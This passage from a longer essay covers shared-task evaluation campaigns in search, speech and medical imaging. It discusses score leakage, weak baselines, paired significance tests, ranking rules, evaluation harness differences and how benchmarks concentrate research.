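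Some of this work may be easier next time because organisers can reuse the software. FeTS used MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical models on private data. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* also describes four smaller pilot studies on tasks such as outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation.

Later rounds of FeTS have concentrated on federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. These rounds simulate the hospitals on one system. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) reports that the sites in the 2024 round were parts of a single dataset, and *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that six teams were evaluated.

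The next round, planned for 2027, will use data from more than 3,500 patients. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 simulated training sites with 4 to 542 patients each. Participants may edit only two files, which control how each site trains the model and how the server combines the results. This makes it easier to tell why one entry beats another, and it avoids weeks of technical support. But a simulation can't show whether the software would run in 26 real hospitals.

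### What can still leak

Even if participants never see the test data, they can learn something about them from the scores. A dishonest team could write a program that outlines the organs properly if the scans show a certain feature and otherwise returns nothing. The team could then tell from its score whether the feature is there.

How much information can leak depends on how many scores the organisers return and how precise they are. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. VISCERAL returned 20 measures for each of 20 structures, or 400 scores for each type of scan. If each carried 10 bits, one submission could reveal 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of text. The real figure would be far lower, because the measures are closely related and the program can't control them exactly. But organisers with very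 sensitive data have good reason to return only a few rounded scores. A 2015 TREC track on finding every relevant document ran submitted programs in a sealed environment and gave participants only summary figures.

Error messages are harder to restrict. When a program crashes, its developers need to know why, but the log can include file names or pieces of a patient's record. Somebody therefore has to read each log before passing it on, which further delays already slow support.

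Trained models can leak information too. The FeTS++ rules forbid participants to send images or patient records from a site to the server, but sites must still send their changes to the model. In experiments with other models, researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes. So although federated learning is much safer than sending the scans, it doesn't guarantee privacy by itself.

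### Can outsiders check the results?

Outsiders can't check a hidden answer key for mistakes or easily try a different scoring method on the same data. Hopfgartner and colleagues accept that this makes an invalid result more likely than in an ordinary campaign, since the organisers control both the data and the system that runs the test.

FeTS provides some evidence of how many mistakes can go unnoticed. After the 2022 round, 16 institutions were able to share test data from 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser checked the radiologists' outlines and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and blood labelled as tumour. Removing these cases did not change the results significantly. This is reassuring about the ranking, though Zenk and colleagues suggest that it may be partly because the training data contained similar errors. Nobody could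 do the same check at the institutions that did not share their data.

Outsiders can still test the scoring software by submitting a program whose correct score they can work out in advance. For example, a program that returns empty outlines should get a Dice score of 0 wherever the radiologists marked a tumour. This test can't reveal errors in the radiologists' own outlines. To find those, the organisers need to let an independent expert examine a sample of the hidden data at the hospital, under the same confidentiality rules as hospital staff.

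## Strong baselines and whether improvements add up

When organisers publish every run, they also leave a record of how well many competent teams did on the same data. Anyone who later tests a new method on that data, or reviews the resulting paper, can look up the median and best scores from the original campaign. In principle, this stops authors from presenting an improvement over a weak baseline as progress. A single laboratory could hardly produce such a record, because it would have to implement dozens of other people's methods and tune each one as carefully as its own.

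### A gain that falls short of the best known result

Many researchers have tested new search methods on the collection from TREC's 2004 Robust track. They usually report average precision. For one topic, the scoring program goes down the ranked list, notes the precision at each relevant document, adds these values up and divides by the number of relevant documents in the collection. In the rail strikes example, the system found relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5, and the collection held twelve. If the system found no others, its average precision is

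(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 12 ≈ 0.19.

If the same three documents were at ranks 3, 4 and 5, it would be only 0.12. The scores below are averages over all topics.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, give the figures for DRMM, a neural network for ranking documents that other researchers had published a few years earlier:

| System | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
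| BM25, a standard keyword formula (the baseline in the DRMM paper) | 0.255 |
| DRMM | 0.279 |
| Best run at TREC in 2004 | 0.333 |

DRMM beat its baseline by 0.024, or 9%, but scored 0.054 below the best TREC run, which was more than ten years old. The baseline was slightly below the median of the comparable 2004 runs (0.258), so about half of those runs had already beaten it.

A method can be worth publishing without beating the best reported result. It may be faster, for example, or other people may be able to add it to a stronger system. But the improvement it brought to a weaker system often disappears in the stronger one.

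### Seven versions of one search system

The best evidence that search systems improved during TREC's early years comes from SMART, a system developed at Cornell University. Chris Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra ran each year's version of SMART on the original 1992 collection, so that all the versions were tested on the same topics. According to Rowe and colleagues, the three researchers found that SMART's results on the main search task had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year.

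In *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, Harman and Buckley (2009) show the scores of seven versions of the SMART system, from 1992 to 1998, on the tasks of all seven years. Effectiveness roughly doubled, so a system that put three good documents in its top ten in 1992 would have put six there by 1998. They consider SMART representative of the field because other systems did about as well.

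The two accounts don't quite match. Doubling in six yearly steps is a gain of about 12% a year, while six steps of 20% to 25% would have tripled or nearly quadrupled the scores. The fast gains probably came early, since four steps of 20% are enough to double a score (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) and Harman and Buckley report that the curve had flattened by 1998. The later versions had an advantage on the 1992 topics because their developers had seen the answers. The tasks from later years partly correct for this, because each one was new to the versions built before it.

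Harman and Buckley credit the early gains to techniques that helped on most topics, such as better weighting of words and pseudo-relevance feedback. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system searches once and assumes the top few documents are relevant, without anyone checking them. It then adds typical words from those documents to the query and searches again. For the rail strikes topic, it might add "walkout" and "mediator".

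Search reached a plateau partly because researchers moved on to newer tasks, such as searching the web, and partly because new techniques helped on some topics and hurt on others, which left the average unchanged. In 2003, 28 people from 12 organisations spent six weeks studying why seven leading systems failed. They analysed 45 topics, spending 11 to 40 person-hours on each. The systems returned different documents, but they usually failed because they all missed the same aspect of the topic. The group thought that existing techniques could do much better on well over half of these topics if a system could select the right one for each.

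### A decade of published gains

Despite the plateau, papers kept reporting improvements. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected the scores reported on several TREC collections at SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and at CIKM from 2004 to 2008. Researchers had reported gains in dozens of experiments, and many of these gains were statistically significant. But Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines were often worse than the median system in the original campaign. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic TREC run (one produced without human help). In a related paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues conclude that the decade brought "no overall gain in absolute retrieval effectiveness" on these collections.

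Statistical significance does not protect against weak baselines. A significance test checks only whether chance could explain the difference between two systems, and a mediocre method can pass it by beating a poor one on nearly every topic.

This result is consistent with the SMART comparison because the two cover different periods. Systems improved a lot from 1992 until about 1997, and then published methods stopped improving at this task. The finding also applies only to searching fixed collections of documents, and much of the field's effort had gone elsewhere by then.

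Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise ten years later, on a single collection. They searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for papers reporting results on the 2004 Robust collection, and found 109 with usable scores. From each paper they took the new method's best score and the best baseline score.

| | All 109 papers | The 18 papers on neural methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
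| Baseline below the TREC median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| New method below the TREC median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| New method below query expansion with default settings | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| New method above the best TREC run | 6 (5.5%) | 0 |

The query expansion in the third row is a free implementation of RM3, a form of pseudo-relevance feedback. Anyone could have run it without tuning and beaten most of the new methods. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper on merging the rankings of several systems, and scores showed no clear upward trend after that. Some of the 109 papers had other aims, such as speed, so a low score isn't always a failure. But a paper about speed still needs a decent baseline, or readers can't tell how much accuracy they are giving up.

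### Why gains may not add up

Suppose a keyword search misses the made-up article about Philadelphia train drivers who plan to "walk out". Query expansion can find it by adding "walk out" to the query. A neural network can also find it, because it has learned that a walkout is a kind of strike. Each method improves on plain keyword search, but once a system uses one of them, adding the other doesn't help with this article. If each method alone finds the same ten extra documents, the combined gain is ten instead of twenty.

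Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens with neural ranking. They first searched the collection with a well-tuned version of RM3, which scored 0.3033. This was already better than the results of 86 of the 109 papers. They then re-sorted its results with each of five published neural models, using a weighted average of the two scores:

score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score.

They chose the weight α on one part of the 249 topics and measured the result on another. Four of the models gave an average precision between 0.2995 and 0.3051, none significantly different from RM3 alone. Only DRMM improved on RM3 significantly, reaching 0.3152 (p = 0.0032). Its gain was 0.012 over this strong baseline, down from 0.024 over the weak one.

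The experiment used one toolkit's versions of the five models and trained them only on TREC's relevance judgments. Yang and colleagues accept that more data might have helped, and the later success of neural search supports this. The weak baselines had hidden how little most of the early models added, and were a poor guide to whether neural search would eventually succeed.

### The same problem in recommender systems

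Researchers working on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products to users, often chose their own data, data splits and measures, so there was usually no official ranking. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, mostly because the others lacked working code or public data. They compared these seven with carefully tuned simple methods, such as nearest neighbours, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. Six of the seven often lost to the simple methods. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

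A larger study by the same group, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covers conference papers from 2015 to 2018. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods they could reproduce. None of the neural methods was consistently better than the older learning methods.

Neither study can show how good the irreproducible methods were. They may have been better, though a method that nobody else can run is a doubtful basis for further work. For the reproducible methods, the most likely explanation is uneven tuning. Authors spend weeks adjusting their own method and then run competing methods with default settings. A shared task largely avoids this, because each method's developers tune it and want it to win.

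### Why strong results went unused

Shared-task campaigns make strong baselines available, but they evidently don't ensure that researchers use them. Retrieval researchers, unlike recommender researchers, had such baselines from TREC, yet a third of the papers in Yang and colleagues' sample still used a baseline below the TREC median.

One innocent reason for using a simple baseline is that a researcher can isolate the effect of a new component by comparing results with and without it. But this shows only that the component helps a simple system. Rebuilding the best system from an old campaign may also take months, because TREC publishes each team's output and a paper, but not a working program. A later researcher can compare scores with the best run but can't easily add a new component to the system that produced it.

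The other reasons have more to do with incentives. Authors need an improvement to get published, and a weak baseline makes one easier to find. Reviewers could insist on a comparison with the best known result, but only if they know what it is. Armstrong and colleagues note that most researchers report only their own experiments, which lets a lack of overall progress go unnoticed. In language processing, authors more often copy the table of earlier results into their paper and add a row, so a poor result stands out.

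Researchers have tried to make strong results easier to find and reuse. In 2009, the same four researchers presented EvaluatIR, an online tool for comparing retrieval systems, which is listed in *Timothy G. Armstrong*, a publication list from the Webis research group. EvaluatIR can't have solved the problem, given what Yang and colleagues found a decade later. They put their list of papers and scores online and built their baseline with Anserini, a free toolkit with step-by-step instructions. The toolkit probably helps more than a list of scores, because researchers can run a strong baseline by following the instructions. Campaign organisers can do the same by putting a strong system into the starting kit.

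Whether improvements generally fail to add up is still open. Yang and colleagues cite a later study that confirmed the finding of Armstrong and colleagues. They also cite another, on making search results more varied, in which the gains did add up once the researchers had tuned the systems better.

Weak baselines also turn up in current work on language models. *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, November 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the small model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long chains of reasoning, the edit raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it ran out of space fell from 93% to 33%. With thinking mode off, which is the default, the unedited model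 scores 44% to 52%. The edit did repair a fault, but the gain was sixfold only when measured against a badly chosen setting. On a Google model that rarely got stuck, the edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

### How much of a lead is luck

A strong baseline still leaves the question of whether a small lead over it means anything. Suppose that a system would answer 90% of all possible questions of some kind correctly. On a test of 1,000 such questions, the standard deviation of its score, also called the standard error, is

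√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the score would lie between about 88.1% and 91.9%. To halve the error, the organisers would need four times as many questions. On MATH-500, at a score of 48%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the edited Qwen model is indistinguishable from the unedited one in its default mode.

If two systems with scores near 90% took separate tests of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.3 points. A lead of one point would then mean very little. But in a shared task all the systems answer the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for everyone. Only the questions on which the two systems differ affect the comparison. If system A alone is right on b questions and system B alone on c, A leads by (b − c)/n, and the standard error of this lead is roughly

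√(b + c) / n.

Suppose that A scores 91% and B 90% on 1,000 questions, and that A alone is right on 25 of them and B alone on 15. The standard error of A's lead is √40/1000, or 0.63 points, half as large as before. The one-point lead is 1.6 times the standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about twice. If the systems were more alike, with A alone right on 15 questions and B alone on 5, the lead would still be one point, but the standard error would fall to 0.45 points and the lead would be fairly convincing.

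This is called a paired comparison, and it requires each system's result on each question. Organisers have these results because they hold all the runs, and when they publish them, later researchers can make the same comparison. Yang and colleagues compared DRMM with RM3 topic by topic, and so could show that a gain of 0.012 was probably real.

### The winner's score is usually too high

Luck inflates the best score among systems from different teams, just as it does among many versions of one system. Suppose twelve teams enter systems that all have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true value, so the winner gets about 91.5% and the last team about 88.5%. With sixty teams, the winner gets about 92.2%.

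This happens even when nobody submits repeatedly or tunes a system to the test, so a strict blind test with one run per team doesn't prevent it. In real campaigns the inflation is smaller, partly because the systems differ in quality. But the team in first place is more likely than the rest to have been lucky, so its score tends to overstate how good its system is.

Significance tests need care for the same reason. Twelve teams form 66 pairs. If all the systems are equally good and the organisers test every pair at the usual 5% level, they should expect about three "significant" differences by chance. They can use a stricter threshold, treat teams they can't separate as tied, or retest the top few systems on fresh data. Organisers may have to name a winner to award a prize, but readers choosing a method are better served by a list of the systems that might be best.

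### Medical imaging contests

Rankings can also change for reasons other than chance. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, collected public information on the 150 biomedical imaging contests they could find up to 2016. They also obtained detailed results from 2015 contests in which programs had to outline organs or tumours, and recalculated the rankings under different conditions. A system's rank often depended on the test images, who had drawn the correct outlines, and how the organisers had combined many scores into one ranking.

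The last of these is easy to overlook, because every method of ranking seems reasonable. Suppose that two programs outline a tumour in three patients and get the following Dice scores, where 1 is a perfect match with the radiologist. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program A | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Program B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

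If the organisers average the scores and then rank the programs, B wins easily. If they rank the programs for each patient and then average the ranks, A wins, because it did better on two patients out of three. A hospital that can't tolerate a bad failure should choose B, while one where a doctor checks every outline might prefer A. The organisers should decide which kind of user they have in mind before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose the rule that produces the winner they want.

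Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that contest reports usually gave only a fraction of the information readers need to interpret the results or repeat the contest. Without the ranking rule and the individual scores, an outsider can't check whether the winner would have won under another reasonable rule.

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents free software for examining rankings. The software uses bootstrapping, which means it draws a new set of test cases at random from the old ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It ranks the systems on the new set and repeats the process many times. If a system comes first in 95% of the draws, its win doesn't depend on a few lucky cases. If three systems each come first about a third of the time, the contest has no clear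 winner. Bootstrapping can't reveal a fault that all the test cases share, such as outlines that a radiologist always draws too large.

### Different conditions for different entrants

All of this assumes that the systems were tested under the same conditions, which is becoming harder to arrange as AI systems get more complicated. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's result that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

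ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on an earlier version of the model, explains the difference. In the standard set-up, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

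The set-up can even change the order of the models. Faisal gives both scores for a Google model and the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% comes from an ARC Prize results list, without the set-up specified. It is presumably an adapted score, because the list's figures for the other two models match their adapted scores. Claude leads by 11 points under standard conditions but trails by two under adapted ones. Google's model is far behind in the first column and almost level in the second.

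OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that retaining the reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model works in practice, since customers can use these features. They also make the test cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, at about $19,000.

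ARC Prize replies that the two set-ups measure different things. A common interface shows how models compare when none of them gets special help, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. It now publishes both scores with labels. This seems the right solution, provided readers compare only scores from the same set-up.

Comparing scores from different set-ups can exaggerate an improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with its score of 99.9% in an adapted set-up. ARC Prize had listed GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July, under the standard set-up. Comparing these two figures gives a thirteenfold improvement in two months. With both models in the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement.

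## How campaigns steer research

A shared task makes one question much cheaper to study than others. Suppose that a doctoral student has to choose between entering a shared task and pursuing an independent question. The shared task takes 160 hours, because the organisers supply the data, the scoring and the baselines. At the publication rate of 91% that Nissim and colleagues found, each expected paper costs 160/0.91 ≈ 176 hours. The independent question takes the same 160 hours plus, say, 340 more to collect data, design a test and run baselines. If reviewers accept half of such papers, each expected paper costs

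(160 + 340) / 0.5 = 1,000 hours.

A student who cares only about the number of papers will therefore enter the shared task. A student who also weighs the value of each paper should choose the independent question only if a paper on it is worth at least nearly six times as much as one from the shared task.

Reviewers and funders add to the effect. A reviewer can compare a score with earlier scores in a minute, but has to think hard about whether an unfamiliar test is fair. A funder without expertise in the field can see whether the scores are rising. Each published entry also gives later researchers another result to build on and compare with, so the next paper on the same question takes even less work. This can all happen even if nobody thinks the shared task is the most important question in the field.

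### DARPA's common evaluations

DARPA used this effect on purpose. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history through documents and 45 interviews. From the 1960s to the early 1980s, DARPA gave a few elite AI groups large grants with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programmes, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers seemed.

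Research on speech recognition had little funding. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal for funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, American funders largely avoided the field until the mid-1980s.

In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a speech recognition competition. Each team would run its program on the same unseen recordings, and the team that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne of DARPA organised the first round in 1987 with two systems. A group at Carnegie Mellon University entered one based on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a statistical one, a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. The statistical system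 won narrowly. The following year, DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won clearly.

Researchers had known about hidden Markov models since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, recalled that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Two small contests gave DARPA a reason to back a method that much of the field looked down on, though they could not settle which approach was better in general.

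In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, defines a common task by its numerical measure, shared training data and open competition. He also told Koch and Peterson that one colleague found formal evaluation "like being in first grade again". Researchers accepted it anyway because money was scarce. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no other kind of speech and language programme could have got funding in America at the time.

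If Church is right, the common evaluations took little away from other approaches, because without them there would have been hardly any research. Nobody can test this, but more than a decade of thin funding makes it plausible. This defence of common evaluations is weaker today, when AI research has plenty of money and funders could pay for several kinds of work.

The evaluations were also only one part of DARPA's programme. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published a summary of an article by Liberman and Wayne. The summary credits the later breakthroughs to the common task method, ambitious numerical targets and several years of steady funding, and also mentions growing amounts of data and computing power. Wayne had every reason to think well of the method, but even this account gives it only part of the credit. DARPA's support did help the method spread, however. *The Benchmarking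 Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and the money to make common tasks the norm in AI, and that this encouraged the move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

### What a common test can do for a field

A common test can steer researchers towards an approach that experts have undervalued. This happened with hidden Markov models in 1988 and again with neural networks in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge by more than ten percentage points. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) carried a lot of stigma. He thinks the field might have needed many more years to accept it without a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

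Organisers can also direct attention to problems that the market neglects. Few companies will pay for speech recognition in a language whose speakers have little money, and a researcher who wants to work on it usually has to collect recordings first. In *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*, Carl Rubino describes two programmes, Babel and MATERIAL, with which his employer, a US intelligence research agency, tried to change this. The programmes also left data that other researchers can use. The agency's choice of languages presumably reflects what American intelligence services want to understand, which may not match what the speakers need.

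TREC had a similar effect on types of search. According to Rowe and colleagues, TREC built test collections for new areas including video, spam and the search for evidence in lawsuits. Some of its tracks later became separate evaluation programmes.

### What the score leaves out

Researchers who compete on a single score have little reason to improve anything else. Parra Escartín and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argue that the top system on a leaderboard may not be the best one to use, because speed and the cost of each prediction also matter.

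Suppose that system A answers 91% of questions correctly at one cent per question, and system B answers 90% at a tenth of a cent. On a million questions, A gives 10,000 more correct answers and costs 9,000 euros more. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks A first for everyone, but A is the better choice only for users who value an extra correct answer at more than 90 cents and don't mind any extra delay.

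The amount of training data a method needs is also often overlooked. Koch and Peterson describe how machine learning papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose that one method reaches 85% accuracy with 1,000 examples and 90% with 100,000, while another reaches 70% and 92%. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans needs the first method, as a learning curve would clearly show. But tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves, and these would usually show only the 90% and the 92%.

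Sometimes the measure is also a poor guide to quality. BLEU, long the standard measure in machine translation, counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. If the human translator wrote "The strike begins on Monday", the correct translation "The walkout starts Monday" shares two of its four words, while the wrong translation "The strike begins on Sunday" shares four of its five. Such scoring errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences. However, Parra Escartín and colleagues note that many researchers tune their systems to BLEU even though critics consider it misleading about both fluency and accuracy. Most participants in their survey reported tuning to a task's measure.

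Organisers could score cost, speed and data use as well as accuracy, and some already limit the hardware. But to combine these measures into one score, someone has to decide how much accuracy a second of delay is worth, and the answer differs between a search engine and a hospital. Organisers can avoid that decision by publishing the figures side by side, though participants will probably still concentrate on whichever figure determines the official ranking.

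A narrow test that claims to measure general ability can steer the field without appearing to. In a 2021 study of how researchers use datasets, Koch, Denton and colleagues, citing work by Deborah Raji and colleagues, observe that researchers value "general purpose" benchmarks although it remains unclear what would make a dataset suitable for that role. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight and found that many claimed to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly but mostly tested science and technical subjects, especially mathematics. A developer who improves a model's mathematics can therefore report progress in "reasoning" without having tested whether the model reasons any better about law or history.

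### How concentrated research has become

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) provides the best figures on how far researchers depend on the same few datasets. It uses data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine learning papers to the datasets they use. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 research areas, such as image generation and face recognition.

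They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets in an area equally often and 1 if they use only one of them. For n datasets with a total of T uses, take the difference in use between each pair of datasets and add these differences up to get S. With the study's correction for small samples, the coefficient is

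G = S / ((n − 1) × T).

Suppose an area has four datasets, which researchers use 26, 7, 4 and 3 times. The six differences between pairs of these counts are 19, 22, 23, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 72, so G = 72 / (3 × 40) = 0.60. The median G for the areas in 2020 was also 0.60. With 22, 9, 6 and 3 uses, G would be 0.50.

After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. This is slightly more than the difference between the two examples, where the most popular dataset's share of all uses rises from 55% to 65%. Concentration was already high in 2015, and the increase was moderate.

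Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other areas. In half of the computer vision areas, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data made for a different purpose. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their method on a dataset made for image generation. Borrowing is easy and often sensible, but it lets the maker of a popular dataset influence work on questions the dataset wasn't designed for.

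Language processing was an exception. Concentration there rose more slowly, if at all, and in half of the areas researchers borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time. Koch and colleagues suggest that language data may be easier to prepare, or that larger communities make more of their own. Shared tasks could be another reason, since the field has many of them and a campaign that releases new data every year gives researchers an alternative to established datasets. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that campaigns concentrate research in the same way as permanently open benchmarks.

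Volunteers and software compiled the study's catalogue, which covers recent papers better than old ones, and the data end before language models became dominant in much of the field. Some concentration is useful for comparing methods, and few institutions can afford to collect data such as driving records from autonomous cars.

### The power of whoever supplies the data

More than half of all dataset use in the study involved data from twelve institutions, mostly in Western countries. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with Bernard Koch, gives the total number of institutions as about 400. On average, each of the twelve therefore accounted for about 32 times as much use as each of the others.

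This shows whose data researchers use, but not that the twelve institutions decide what researchers study, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Their best example of why it might matter is face recognition. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government had provided all the funding for four of the eight leading datasets, and those four accounted for a third of all use. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was a collection of photographs of well-known people that its makers withdrew after a controversy about privacy. An institution that wants to identify people in photographs may weigh their privacy differently from the people themselves.

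Suppliers can also influence research by withholding data. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite the search researcher David Hawking, who observed in 2015 that very large or sensitive datasets were hard to share, and that this was already reducing the proportion of non-industrial work at SIGIR, the main retrieval conference. A university group can't easily study how millions of people search if only the search companies have the records. Campaigns that run participants' software on a company's servers give outsiders some access, but the company still chooses which problem they work on.

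### Did benchmarks narrow the choice of methods?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking, by which they mean ranking methods by their accuracy on shared data, helped turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks. If only the best score earns a good publication, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. A researcher who starts from a different method may need years to catch up, with nothing to publish in the meantime.

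To measure the change, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five kinds of method. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while the numbers for the other methods stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share fell. For example, a method used in 200 papers a year would drop from 5% to 1.7% of the field if the field grew from 4,000 to 12,000 papers a year. The other methods therefore lost share mainly because newcomers chose deep learning, and less because researchers abandoned existing work.

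Benchmarks are unlikely to have produced the monoculture by themselves, because it should then have appeared much earlier. Researchers had competed on common tests since the late 1980s, and for 25 years several kinds of method led in turn. Decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions, were popular around 1990, and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, took over in the mid-1990s.

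Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and give several other causes. In 2007, researchers showed that graphics processors could train neural networks much faster. ImageNet then supplied 1.3 million labelled images, far more than academic researchers had ever had. Other methods could not make as much use of the processors or the images. Large technology companies had the data and computers to go further. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion dollars on AI research, compared with just over six billion from the US government.

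These causes are hard to separate, because ImageNet was both a training set and a benchmark. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded large networks for their accuracy, and researchers had to rely more on benchmarks because the networks were so hard to understand. This explanation is more convincing than one in which benchmarks simply caused the narrowing. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a description of Koch's work, still calls the move to benchmarking "pivotal", which is stronger than the evidence allows. To show that it was pivotal, someone would need to compare research areas that had the same hardware and data but relied on benchmarks to different degrees.

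A less worrying explanation is also possible: researchers moved to deep learning because it worked better. Ignoring AlexNet's result to preserve variety would have been a mistake. Koch and Peterson themselves note that the narrow approach has brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence, and recent results have strengthened this argument. The book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) accepts most of the ethical objections to benchmarks, but it also treats their success in driving progress as undeniable.

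Most likely, better hardware and more data gave deep learning its advantage, and benchmarks made everyone notice it quickly but gave little credit to methods with other strengths. Some of the lost variety was probably valuable, such as methods that need less data or whose decisions people can explain. Nobody knows how valuable, because we can't observe what researchers would have found if more of them had continued with those methods.

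Kenneth Church, who helped to bring statistical methods back into language research around 1990, has mixed feelings about their success. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, report that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. They quote Church's earlier remark that supporters of the statistical movement had only wanted to make room for their own work, and that "now there is no longer much room for anything else". They still prefer evaluation to letting the most senior person win arguments, but they worry that publication will come to depend on scores alone, without any explanation of why a method works.

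### When researchers stop following

A campaign attracts researchers only if it offers them something they lack. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, wrote that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he also told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. This is one person's judgment, but it fits the companies' incentives. A company with billions of web pages and records of users' clicks saves nothing by using a smaller public collection, and results from that collection may not hold on the company's own data. Universities had no such data, so TREC could continue to influence their research even as its influence on companies weakened.

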